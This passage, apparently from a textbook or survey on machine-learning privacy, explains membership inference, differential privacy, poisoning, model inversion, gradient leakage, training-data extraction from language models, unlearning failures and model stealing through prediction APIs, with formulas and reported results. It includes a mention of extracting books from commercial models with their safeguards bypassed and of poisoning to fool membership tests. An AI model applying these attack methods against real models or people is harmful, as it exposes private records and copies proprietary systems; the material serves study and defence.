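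"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested simple defences on a hospital model trained for the study. Without any defence, the attack was right 83% of the time. Rounding the model's probabilities to one decimal place reduced this only to 81%. When the model returned just the predicted procedure, the attack was still right 73% of the time, because the model makes different mistakes on members of the training data than on non-members. Penalising large parameters during training worked better, cutting the attack's accuracy to 66% and slightly improving the model's own accuracy, from 55% to 56%. A penalty five times stronger made the attack almost useless, at 52%, but reduced the model's accuracy to 35%.

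### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) objected to judging attacks by their average accuracy in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time for everybody. But the first exposes some people completely, while the second is practically useless.

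This problem affects the simplest attack, which calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a fixed threshold. On a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which it rated the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Some photographs are so easy that any decent model classifies them with high confidence, whether or not they were in its training data. The attack's success came from photographs with a very high loss, which were almost certainly not members.

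Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of members that an attack correctly identifies (the true-positive rate) and the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members (the false-positive rate). The true-positive rate should be measured at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, because an attacker who wants to expose someone needs to be confident about that person, even if the attack finds few people overall.

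### The likelihood-ratio attack

Their own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), judges each record against its own history. The attacker trains many shadow models on random halves of a large data set, so that about half of them have seen any given record. For that record, the attacker collects the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives to the correct label and converts it into a score:

$$\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

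The conversion spreads out values near 0 and 1, so that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of models trained with the record and another to the scores of those trained without it, then computes the target model's score $s$ and compares how likely it is under each:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

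Suppose a patient's record has scores with a mean of 4 when it is in the training data and 2 when it is not, both with a variance of 1. If the target model's score is 5, then

$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(5-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(5-2)^2/2}} = e^{4} \approx 55$$

The score is 55 times as likely if the patient is a member as if not, but the probability of membership also depends on what share of the candidates are members. If only 1% are, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and the score raises them to about 55 to 99, a probability of 36%. If half are, the same score means a probability of 98%.

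The same example shows why the false-positive rate has to be so low. If 100 of 10,000 candidates are members and the two groups follow these distributions, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate flags about 37 members and 99 non-members. A threshold with a 0.1% rate flags about 14 members and 10 non-members, so most of the candidates it flags are members.

| Attack | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% false positives, CIFAR-100 |
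|---|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Original shadow-model attack | 59.6% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Earlier attack on unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 27.6% |

The third attack has the lowest average accuracy in the table, but it finds more members than the two above it. Like LiRA, it accounts for how hard each record is to classify. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) also builds on LiRA and finds that setting a separate threshold for each record greatly improves membership inference.

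LiRA used 256 shadow models in these tests, although using more than 64 helped little. It worked just as well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's, as long as both came from the same source. A version that needs less computation trains all its shadow models without the record in question, so the attacker can prepare them before choosing whom to look for. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this version found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

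Unusual records are the easiest to identify as training data. Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 mislabelled photographs to a training set. Models trained with and without a mislabelled photograph gave much more distinct scores for it than they did for an ordinary one. A hospital's most exposed patients would probably be those with the most unusual records.

LiRA also showed that the gap between training and test accuracy does not reliably predict how many members an attack can find. Some networks with the same gap differed a hundredfold in that number. Accuracy measures only whether the top label is right, so it misses differences in confidence. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. A developer can compute that ratio without training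 any shadow models, but because it uses average losses, it may look safe even when a few people are exposed.

### The limit set by differential privacy

Resisting today's attacks doesn't guarantee that a model will resist a better one. Differential privacy gives a limit that applies to every attack. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

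$$P(M(D') \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D) \in S) + \delta$$

This is possible only if the procedure is random. A small $\varepsilon$ means that one record hardly changes the probability of any result. (In earlier sections, $\varepsilon$ was the size of a perturbation.) $\delta$ is a very small allowance for cases in which the limit set by $\varepsilon$ fails.

The bound on membership inference follows directly. Let $D'$ contain the patient's record and $D$ be the same data without it. Any attack answers "member" for some trained models and "not a member" for the rest, so let $S$ be the models for which it answers "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

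$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives this inequality in the same way. According to *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), limits of this kind on every attack's errors also imply the definition, so the two are equivalent.

With $\varepsilon = 1$, a negligible $\delta$ and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can find more than $2.718 \times 0.1\%$, or about 0.27%, of members. LiRA found 8.4% of members on the unprotected CIFAR-10 model. In the example where 1% of candidates are in the training data, a positive result could raise the probability of membership to at most 2.7%, instead of 36%.

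The protection weakens quickly as $\varepsilon$ grows. At $\varepsilon = 7$, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1,100, so at a false-positive rate of 0.1% the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing. Such training may still help in practice. Carlini and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that even training with theoretically meaningless guarantees might stop LiRA at low false-positive rates. But a developer who depends on this is again relying on the weakness of known attacks.

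What counts as one record also matters. The Texas data has a record for each hospital stay, and a patient may have several. For a patient with five records, removing them all means applying the definition five times, which turns $\varepsilon = 1$ into $\varepsilon = 5$ and raises the bound from 0.27% to about 15%. To protect patients rather than individual stays, a hospital has to treat all of a patient's records as one.

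### Training with noisy gradients

The usual way to give a neural network this guarantee is to change how each training step uses the gradient. The program computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each of the $B$ examples in a batch, shortens any that are longer than a limit $C$, adds them up, and adds random noise before updating the parameters:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B} \left( \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I) \right)$$

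Shortening the gradients limits how much any one patient can change the model, and the noise hides a change of that size. Every step reveals a little more about the data, so $\varepsilon$ grows with the length of training, but adding more noise keeps it lower.

The noise is large compared with the sum of the shortened gradients. With a million parameters, a batch of 1,000 examples, and $C = \sigma = 1$, the noise has a typical length of $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$. The sum of the shortened gradients can be at most that long, and only if they all point in exactly the same direction. Much of the noise cancels over many steps, and larger batches help, but the model still ends up less accurate than it would have been without the noise.

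How much accuracy the model loses depends on the data and on $\varepsilon$. Geiping and colleagues lost more than 20 percentage points, but they chose the noise to stop their poisoning attack rather than to reach a particular $\varepsilon$. Part of the loss may be unavoidable. Carlini and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model has to memorise some examples to reach the best possible accuracy. Those are likely to be the rare cases, and shortening the gradients limits what the model can learn from a rare case more than from one that resembles hundreds of others.

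### Language models

LiRA needs dozens of shadow models, and training them takes a lot of compute when the target is a language model. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 shadow models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect attack.

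They first trained each model in a realistic way, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter and a single pass through the data. LiRA beat guessing at every size, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for the model with 85 million parameters, and it reached only 0.553 for the one with a billion. AUC didn't rise or fall steadily with model size, since the larger models also had more training text. When every model was trained on the same 8.3 million documents, LiRA worked better on the larger ones.

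Repeating the training text made the attack more effective. A model trained on half the text for two passes had an AUC of 0.744, compared with 0.620 for one trained on all of it for a single pass. Another model, trained for ten passes, reached 0.797. Changing the order of the training data could also change the result for an individual document, so the attack could identify it as training data for one model but not for another trained on the same text. Running this test on a leading commercial model would require training more than a hundred similar models, so the results provide little direct evidence about models of that size.

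### Tests that compared different periods

Several earlier papers had reported an AUC of about 0.8 for attacks that needed no shadow models. Hayes and colleagues explain that these papers usually tested the attacks on members taken from text written before the model's training data ended and non-members taken from text written afterwards. The two groups therefore differ in date as well as membership. An article about an event from last month is unfamiliar to the model because the event is new, and a program could recognise it as a non-member from the date alone. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which classifiers that never queried the model did better on such tests than the published attacks.

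The problem is easy to repeat. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) points out that time differences between members and non-members explain many earlier successes, then reports large gains for its own attack. But some of its non-members are facts from after the model's pretraining, and others are questions paired with wrong answers. A model that has learned the right answer will assign a low probability to the wrong one whether or not that question was in its training data, so the gains may partly reflect the model's general knowledge.

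A useful check is to run the attack on a model trained on neither the members nor the non-members. In one comparison, Banaei and colleagues took the members from papers' LaTeX source files and the non-members from PDFs. The attack separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.84 even on a model trained on neither, purely because their formats differed, so the researchers discarded the result.

### A controlled test on OLMo 2

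The main experiment by Banaei and colleagues removes most of these differences by assigning membership at random. It uses OLMo 2, an open language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which it was used. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the one-billion-parameter version, replacing a small part of the text with their own documents. They paired each document with another from the same kind of source, of similar length and equally difficult for the model, and tossed a coin to decide which of the two to include in the training data. The institute's original model, trained on the same text apart from the replacements, served as the control.

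The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, which was then trained once on one document from each pair. In 85.4% of pairs, training raised the likelihood of the inserted document more than that of its partner. A single exposure therefore has a measurable effect, but the effect is too small to identify most documents. Using the original model for comparison, the attack had an AUC of 0.767 and found only 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, more than 99 in 100 flagged documents would be false alarms.

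No real attacker has such a perfect comparison model. A model trained on the same text in a different order was nearly as good, with an AUC of 0.745, while attacks with no comparison model reached at most 0.566. One reason for the poor results is that training on scientific papers also raised the probability the model gave to similar papers it had not been trained on. This increase was larger than the extra increase for papers that were in the training data.

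Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were much easier to identify. With a threshold set for those posts alone, the attack found 52% of members at a 1% false positive rate. The attack also found more scientific papers when the model had been trained on them repeatedly. The share found rose from 6% after one exposure to 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the last two figures come from only about 100 pairs each.

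Testing a whole collection is far easier than testing one document. With 13 matched pairs, the researchers would have had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. Publishers who have kept back comparable documents may therefore be able to use the method to check whether a developer trained on their archive. But the test can fail badly if the documents are not comparable. When the researchers compared 13 scientific papers that the model had not been trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

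A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model on its own notes than to pretrain one, and fine-tuning carries a higher risk. The data set is smaller, the model usually trains on it several times, and an attacker can compare the fine-tuned model with the public version. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models on short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned one predicts the text better. Fine-tuning makes a few specialist words more likely in every document, and counting keeps them from dominating the result. Across eleven data sets, the attack had an average AUC of 0.839 and found 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier attack. If 1% of the candidates were members, about one in eight flagged documents would have been in the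 training data.

### Poisoning that exposes other people's records

None of these attackers alters the model. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed in *Truth Serum* that an attacker who can add training data can make other people's records easier to detect. The attacker wants the presence of the original record to make as much difference to the model as possible. Adding more copies of that record would not help, because the model would then memorise it whether or not the original was there.

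The idea is easiest to see in a classifier that takes a majority vote among the three nearest training examples. The attacker adds two copies of the target, one with the right label and one with a wrong label, and a third example that is very close to the target and has the same wrong label. If the target is in the data, the three nearest examples are the target and its two copies, and the right label wins by two votes to one. If it isn't, the nearby example takes its place and the wrong label wins. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty, from one query, whether the target was in the training data.

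A similar trick works on neural networks, although they are less predictable. Tramèr and colleagues added mislabelled copies of a photograph to the training data, which made the correctly labelled original an outlier. With eight copies, about 0.03% of the training data, LiRA identified 59% of the targeted CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, up from 7% without the copies.

For example, models trained without poisoning gave the right label for one photograph of a ship a probability of 99.99–100% if they had trained on it and 99.98–100% if they had not, so the two cases were almost impossible to tell apart. After 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, the range was 0.4–28.5% for models that had trained on the original and 0–2.4% for those that had not. Any probability above 2.4% therefore indicated that the model had trained on the original.

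The attack does the most harm to people whose photographs were hardest to detect without it. For these photographs, four mislabelled copies raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%. Poisoning also brings the scores of different photographs onto a similar scale, which makes shadow models nearly unnecessary. With 16 copies, a single threshold for all photographs found 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

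The attacker has to know the target record, or something close to it, before training begins, unless they supply a large part of the training data. Two hospitals, for example, might train a model together using cryptography that hides each one's records from the other. In an experiment of this kind with photographs, the dishonest party supplied half the training data and gave all of it the same label. This raised the share of the other party's training records that could be identified, at a 0.1% false positive rate, from 9% to 16%. The cryptography did not prevent this because the leak came from the finished model.

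Limiting how much any one example can contribute to the loss weakened the targeted attack but left ordinary membership inference almost as effective as before. A much stricter limit brought ordinary attacks close to chance but reduced the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, and poisoning could still triple the attack's success. Differential privacy protects better against poisoning because its definition covers every possible data set, including a poisoned one, so with $\varepsilon = 1$ the 0.27% bound still applies.

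Poisoning can also make a membership test give the wrong answer. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the text used to fine-tune language models with text designed to mislead the test, without changing whether the target document counted as a member. Their attack lowered the accuracy of existing tests to well below chance, and replacing a single text was enough to make a member look like a non-member. An author could use the same method to make a developer appear to have trained on a book it never used. A positive test is therefore weak evidence in a copyright dispute if the claimant could have added text to the websites that the developer collected.

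## Prescriptions, faces and books: recovering training data from a model

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker starts with less, perhaps part of a medical record, a person's name or the first line of a novel, and tries to recover the rest. The results are harder to interpret, because a good guess about one patient may come from what the model learned about patients in general.

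### A gene from a prescription

The right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) trained a linear regression on 2,644 patients to predict the dose from these genes and from details such as age, height, weight and race. Medical researchers often publish such models but keep the patients' records private.

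The attacker has the model, knows a patient's actual dose $y$ and some of the other details, and wants to know a gene variant. The attack, called model inversion, runs the model on every possible version of the record and gives each variant $v$ a score:

$$S(v) = \sum_{x' :\, x'_{\text{gene}} = v} \pi(y, f_w(x')) \prod_i p_i(x'_i)$$

The sum covers all records $x'$ that have the variant and match what the attacker knows. Each $p_i$ is the share of patients with a given value, and $\pi$ is how likely the true dose is to be $y$ when the model predicts $f_w(x')$. For a linear regression, $\pi$ is a bell curve centered on the prediction, and researchers often publish its width with the model.

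Suppose three variants are equally common and, for one patient, the model predicts a weekly dose of 45, 35 or 25 mg depending on the variant, with a typical error of 10 mg. If the patient takes 27 mg, the bell curve gives the variants relative weights of 0.20, 0.73 and 0.98. The attacker picks the third, which has a probability of 51%.

In the experiment, the attack identified the VKORC1 variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common one. A model trained specifically to predict the variant did only about 5 percentage points better. For CYP2C9, neither method beat guessing the most common variant, which was right for 75% of patients.

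### Facts about a group or about a person

Shokri and colleagues objected that the link between gene and dose is a scientific fact that holds for every patient, including those whose records the model never saw. Two comparisons can test this objection. Let $a_{\text{in}}$ be the attack's accuracy when the model's training data included the person's record, $a_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy when the data did not, and $a_0$ the accuracy of an attacker who has the same background knowledge but no model. Then

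$$a_{\text{in}} - a_0 = (a_{\text{in}} - a_{\text{out}}) + (a_{\text{out}} - a_0)$$

The first bracket measures what the model kept from that person's record, and the second measures what it reveals about people like them.

For VKORC1, the attack was 3 points less accurate on patients outside the training data, so only about 3 points of the 22-point gain came from the patients' own records. The other 19 may partly reflect a weak baseline. The baseline always guessed the most common variant, ignoring the patient's race and other details that an attacker with suitable statistics could use without the model.

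Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, used a stronger baseline for attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a record and wants to learn one sensitive value. Their baseline attacker trained a separate network to predict the missing value from other records, without using the target model. On an expanded version of the Texas hospital data, the best black-box attack predicted patients' ethnicity with 74% accuracy, compared with 72% for both the baseline and always guessing the most common value.

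They then asked each attacker to name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic. The table shows what share of those patients were Hispanic, by how many similar records the attacker had.

| Attacker | 5,000 records | 500 records | 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| White-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

The white-box attack looked for neurons whose activity correlated with the sensitive value. It helped most when the attacker had few records, because the model supplied statistics the attacker lacked. An attacker with 5,000 records gained almost nothing.

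Researchers disagree about whether this counts as a privacy violation. Shokri and colleagues argue that nobody can prevent disclosures that follow from population statistics. Jayaraman and Evans reply that a model does harm if it helps someone guess a person's secret, even if that person never contributed data. The two kinds of leak also need different remedies, because withdrawing one person's record doesn't remove a pattern learned from thousands of others.

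Differential privacy limits only the first bracket. It did stop the warfarin attack at $\varepsilon \le 1$, apparently because the noise was large enough to also obscure the link between gene and dose, which doctors need. In simulated clinical trials by Fredrikson and colleagues, dosing models with $\varepsilon \le 5$ raised the risk of death and other harms to as much as 1.26 times the risk under the usual fixed starting dose.

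In some cases the leak does come from individual records. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, attacked decision trees, which sort people by a series of questions. An online service had published the trees together with the number of training examples that followed each path. One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether they had ever cheated on a partner. An attacker who knows someone's other answers can use the counts to see whether people with those answers mostly went down the "yes" or the "no" paths.

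The attack flagged only 21% of the respondents who had said in the survey that they had cheated, but it flagged no one else. The researchers then trained new trees on half the respondents. On average, the attack's precision was 593 times as high for that half as for the rest, so it almost never worked on people outside the training data.

The same rule applies when a service also explains its predictions, for instance by listing the features that mattered most. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) argues that researchers should test the same attacker with and without the explanation. Many studies also change the search method or the number of queries when they add the explanation, so they can't show how much the explanation contributed.

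### A face from a name

An attacker can try every variant of a gene, but not every possible photograph. In the 2015 paper, Fredrikson and colleagues therefore used gradients to recover faces from a classifier that recognised 40 people, trained on seven black-and-white photographs of each. The attack starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes it to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen name $t$:

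$$x \leftarrow x - \lambda \nabla_x \left(1 - f_t(x)\right)$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the confidence that $x$ shows the person, and $\lambda$ is the step size. This is close to an evasion attack without a perturbation budget.

The simplest classifier had one weight per pixel for each person, and the attack on it took 1.4 seconds. Online workers saw the reconstructed face beside five photographs and either picked the matching person or said that nobody matched. They were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. The attack produced blurrier faces from two networks with hidden layers.

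The simplest classifier leaks so much because each training step adds multiples of the training photographs to its weights or subtracts them. The weights for one person therefore come to resemble a blend of that person's pictures, with other people's subtracted. The attack recovers this blend rather than any particular photograph. When Shokri and colleagues tried the method on a CIFAR-10 network, whose classes each contain many different objects, the results were unrecognisable.

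Later attacks search only among realistic images, using a generator trained on other people's faces to find a face that the target model assigns to the chosen person. The results look much better, but their realistic details may come from the generator rather than the target model. *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by adding a black square to some training images. Two of the attacks clearly reproduced the square, so they recovered something from the training data. But the square was in many images, so this is again evidence only that the attacks can recover features shared by a group of images.

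None of the ten attacks in that benchmark recovered a training set exactly. Using one of the best attacks, the researchers made six reconstructions of each of 1,000 faces, from models trained on between 1,000 and 20,000 images, and asked GPT-4o which was closest to the original. For 325 faces, it usually chose the reconstruction from the model with the smallest training set, and for 68, the one from the model with the largest. The researchers had selected the candidates by comparing them with the real photographs, which an attacker couldn't do. The test therefore shows which models are more exposed, but not how often an attack would succeed.

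### Images from shared gradients

Gradients reveal much more than a finished model does, because each one depends on only a few examples. Suppose the first layer of a network computes $z = Wx + b$ from an image $x$. The gradients for one image are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\, x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_i} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}$$

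Dividing the first by the second gives the pixel $x_j$ exactly, if the second is not zero. In federated learning, a server that receives such a gradient from a phone can therefore compute the picture that the phone used to produce it.

Most image networks start with a different kind of layer, so the attacker has to search. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han started with a random image $x'$ and label $y'$ and adjusted both until they produced nearly the same gradient $g$ as the one the participant had sent:

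$$\min_{x',\, y'} \; \left\| \nabla_w \ell(f_w(x'), y') - g \right\|^2$$

Larger batches make this harder because the participant sends only the average gradient. With a batch of two images, the division above gives a blend of both. If the first image's gradient at a neuron is three times the second's, the blend is 75% the first image and 25% the second. But a neuron that responds to only one image in the batch still reveals that image exactly. In *Inverting Gradients* (2020), Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues could still recognise a few of the pictures they reconstructed from a batch of 100.

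Running several training steps on the phone before it sends an update also helps, because the attacker then has to reproduce the whole sequence. Cryptography that shows the server only the sum of many participants' updates works like a larger batch. These protections are weaker if the server is dishonest. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues showed in *Robbing the Fed* (2021) that a server can change the model it sends out so that it can again separate individual images from the updates.

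Noise is more dependable but makes the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues found that noise with a variance of 0.0001 hardly affected their attack, while a variance of 0.01 stopped it but substantially reduced the model's accuracy. The attack is also less reliable than its best-known recovered images suggest. When Wen and colleagues ran it on a larger network trained on faces, the recovered images scored at most 0.04 on a similarity scale where identical images score 1.

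### Text that a model can recite

A language model can generate its own candidates for reconstruction. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had GPT-2 write 600,000 passages and then looked for those it might have copied from its training data. Low perplexity alone is a poor test, because a phrase repeated over and over is also easy to predict. One of their better tests compared GPT-2 with a smaller model:

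$$r(x) = \frac{\log \text{PPL}_{\text{small}}(x)}{\log \text{PPL}_{\text{large}}(x)}$$

PPL stands for perplexity. A high ratio means that the text is far more predictable to the larger model than to the smaller one, which suggests memorisation. This check is a membership test, which is why Wang and Luan say extraction can be reduced to membership inference. The researchers examined 1,800 candidates and found 604 in the training data, including people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some appeared in only one document.

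*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) measured what makes text easier to extract. The researchers prompted models with the beginning of a training passage and counted how often the models continued it word for word. The rate rose with the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and a model ten times larger completed about 19 percentage points more of the passages. A model with 6 billion parameters completed 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450 tokens. The researchers deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample, so these rates don't apply to the whole training set.

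More recent work measures whole books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) splits a book into overlapping passages, gives the model 50 tokens and computes the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

$$p = \prod_{k=1}^{50} P(\text{token}_k \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

This test is demanding because even if a model gave every correct token a probability of 90%, $p$ would be only 0.5%. For $p$ to reach 50%, the average probability per token has to be about 98.6%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed that 50% threshold for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Llama 1 65B, an older model of about the same size, did so for 4.4%, so size alone does not explain the result.

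The study also gave Llama 3.1 70B the book's first line and let it continue from its own output. The model reproduced nearly the whole book almost word for word. General knowledge about fantasy novels couldn't produce this, so the objection to model inversion doesn't apply. But the result doesn't prove that the developer trained on one particular copy, because many copies of a famous book, and quotations from it, exist online.

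*Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models from 2025. Their probabilities are mostly hidden, so the paper measured how much of a book appeared in the output in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the same Harry Potter book, the share was 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% for Grok 3. With their safeguards bypassed, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 produced 4.0%. Test conditions differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them by how much they have memorised. A low figure may mean only that the model stopped answering.

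Courts have disagreed about whether such a model contains a copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics memorised in a model's parameters are a reproduction under copyright law. The same month, the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator's parameters were not an "infringing copy", because they did not store the photographs. Both were first-instance rulings, and they involved different laws and different kinds of model.

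### Why some memorisation may be useful

Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined memorisation as the difference that one example makes to the model's answer on that same example:

$$\text{mem}(i) = P\left(f_{D}(x_i) = y_i\right) - P\left(f_{D \setminus i}(x_i) = y_i\right)$$

Here $f_D$ is a model trained on all the data and $f_{D \setminus i}$ is one trained without example $i$. A score near 1 means the model gets example $i$ right only because it trained on that example.

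He argues that real data contains many rare types of case. Suppose 2,000 of a hospital's 10,000 records are each the only example of a rare type of patient, and each type makes up about one in 10,000 future patients. Together these types account for about 20% of future patients. A model that doesn't learn from its one example of each type will get many of these patients wrong. With only one example, training also can't distinguish a rare type of patient from an error in the record, so the most accurate model memorises both.

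In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang tested this on image classifiers. Removing the memorised examples from the training data reduced accuracy on new images more than removing the same number at random. This supports the theory for labels, but not for the text of novels. Models memorise popular books because those books are common, and the theory doesn't imply that a model has to store them word for word to write well.

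### What the defences leave behind

Removing repeated text from the training data is the easiest defence. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reported that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. Some memorisation remains because a model can memorise a text that appears only once, and because deduplication misses reworded copies and short quotations.

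Wen and colleagues cite research on a "privacy onion effect", in which removing the most vulnerable records makes others vulnerable. This makes removal less effective than it sounds.

Output filters block answers that match the training data. The filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) stopped every exact copy, but the model could still produce close variants. A filter also leaves the parameters unchanged, so it offers no protection once a developer has released them. Rounding a classifier's confidence scores has the same weakness, because an attacker with the parameters could compute the exact scores. Fredrikson and colleagues found that rounding to the nearest 0.05 ruined the black-box reconstruction of faces, but they didn't test an adaptive attack.

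Unlearning tries to make a trained model forget chosen data. Retraining from scratch without the data achieves this fully but takes a lot of computation, so most methods adjust the existing parameters instead. Good test results after such an adjustment can be misleading. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. Models treated with these methods retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the researchers stored the parameters with 4 bits each, a routine way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The adjustments had been so small that rounding erased many of them.

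Even when unlearning succeeds, an attacker may be able to tell which class was removed from a classifier. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) does this with model inversion, which should recover features of every class except the unlearned one. People can't recognise the recovered images, but before unlearning the model classifies them about as confidently as real ones. If a face classifier has one class per person, the attack could reveal who asked to be removed.

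## Prediction services: copying a model through its answers

A company that sells predictions usually keeps its model's parameters on its own servers and charges for each query. Every answer reveals a little about the model, and an attacker who collects enough of them can build a copy and stop paying. The attacker can also use the copy in other attacks, for instance as a surrogate for preparing evasion attacks.

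In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues studied services from Amazon, BigML, Google and Microsoft that trained models on customers' data. All four returned a precise confidence score with each predicted label, and the simplest attacks turn those scores into equations.

### Solving for the parameters

A logistic regression with $d$ features has $d$ weights and a bias $\beta$. Its confidence is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, which rearranges to

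$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + \beta$$

The attacker knows $x$ and $p$, so each answer is a linear equation in the $d+1$ unknown parameters. With $d+1$ answers the attacker can solve for all of them, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. For a model with two features, three queries are enough:

| Query | Confidence | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $\beta = 0$ |
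| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | $w_1 + \beta = 1$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | −2 | $w_2 + \beta = -2$ |

The bias is 0 and the weights are 1 and −2. The attacker can now work out every other answer without paying for it. At (1, 1), for example, the log-odds are −1 and the confidence is 0.269.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to copy two-class models trained on public data. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, copying one of these models costs less than ten cents. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the size of the training set, so a model trained on millions of records can be as cheap to copy as one trained on a hundred.

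With more than two classes, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker searches for parameters that reproduce the service's probabilities, much as ordinary training searches for parameters that reproduce labels. The same approach also worked on a small neural network with 2,225 parameters. After 11,125 queries, the copy gave the same label as the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

Decision trees need a different method, because their scores jump from one value to another. All inputs that reach the same end point of the tree get the same score, so an unusual score identifies the end point. The attacker changes one feature at a time to narrow down the tree's threshold, where the score changes. BigML also accepted queries with missing features and stopped at the first question about one of them, so the attacker could map the tree from the top down.

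| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Census income | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
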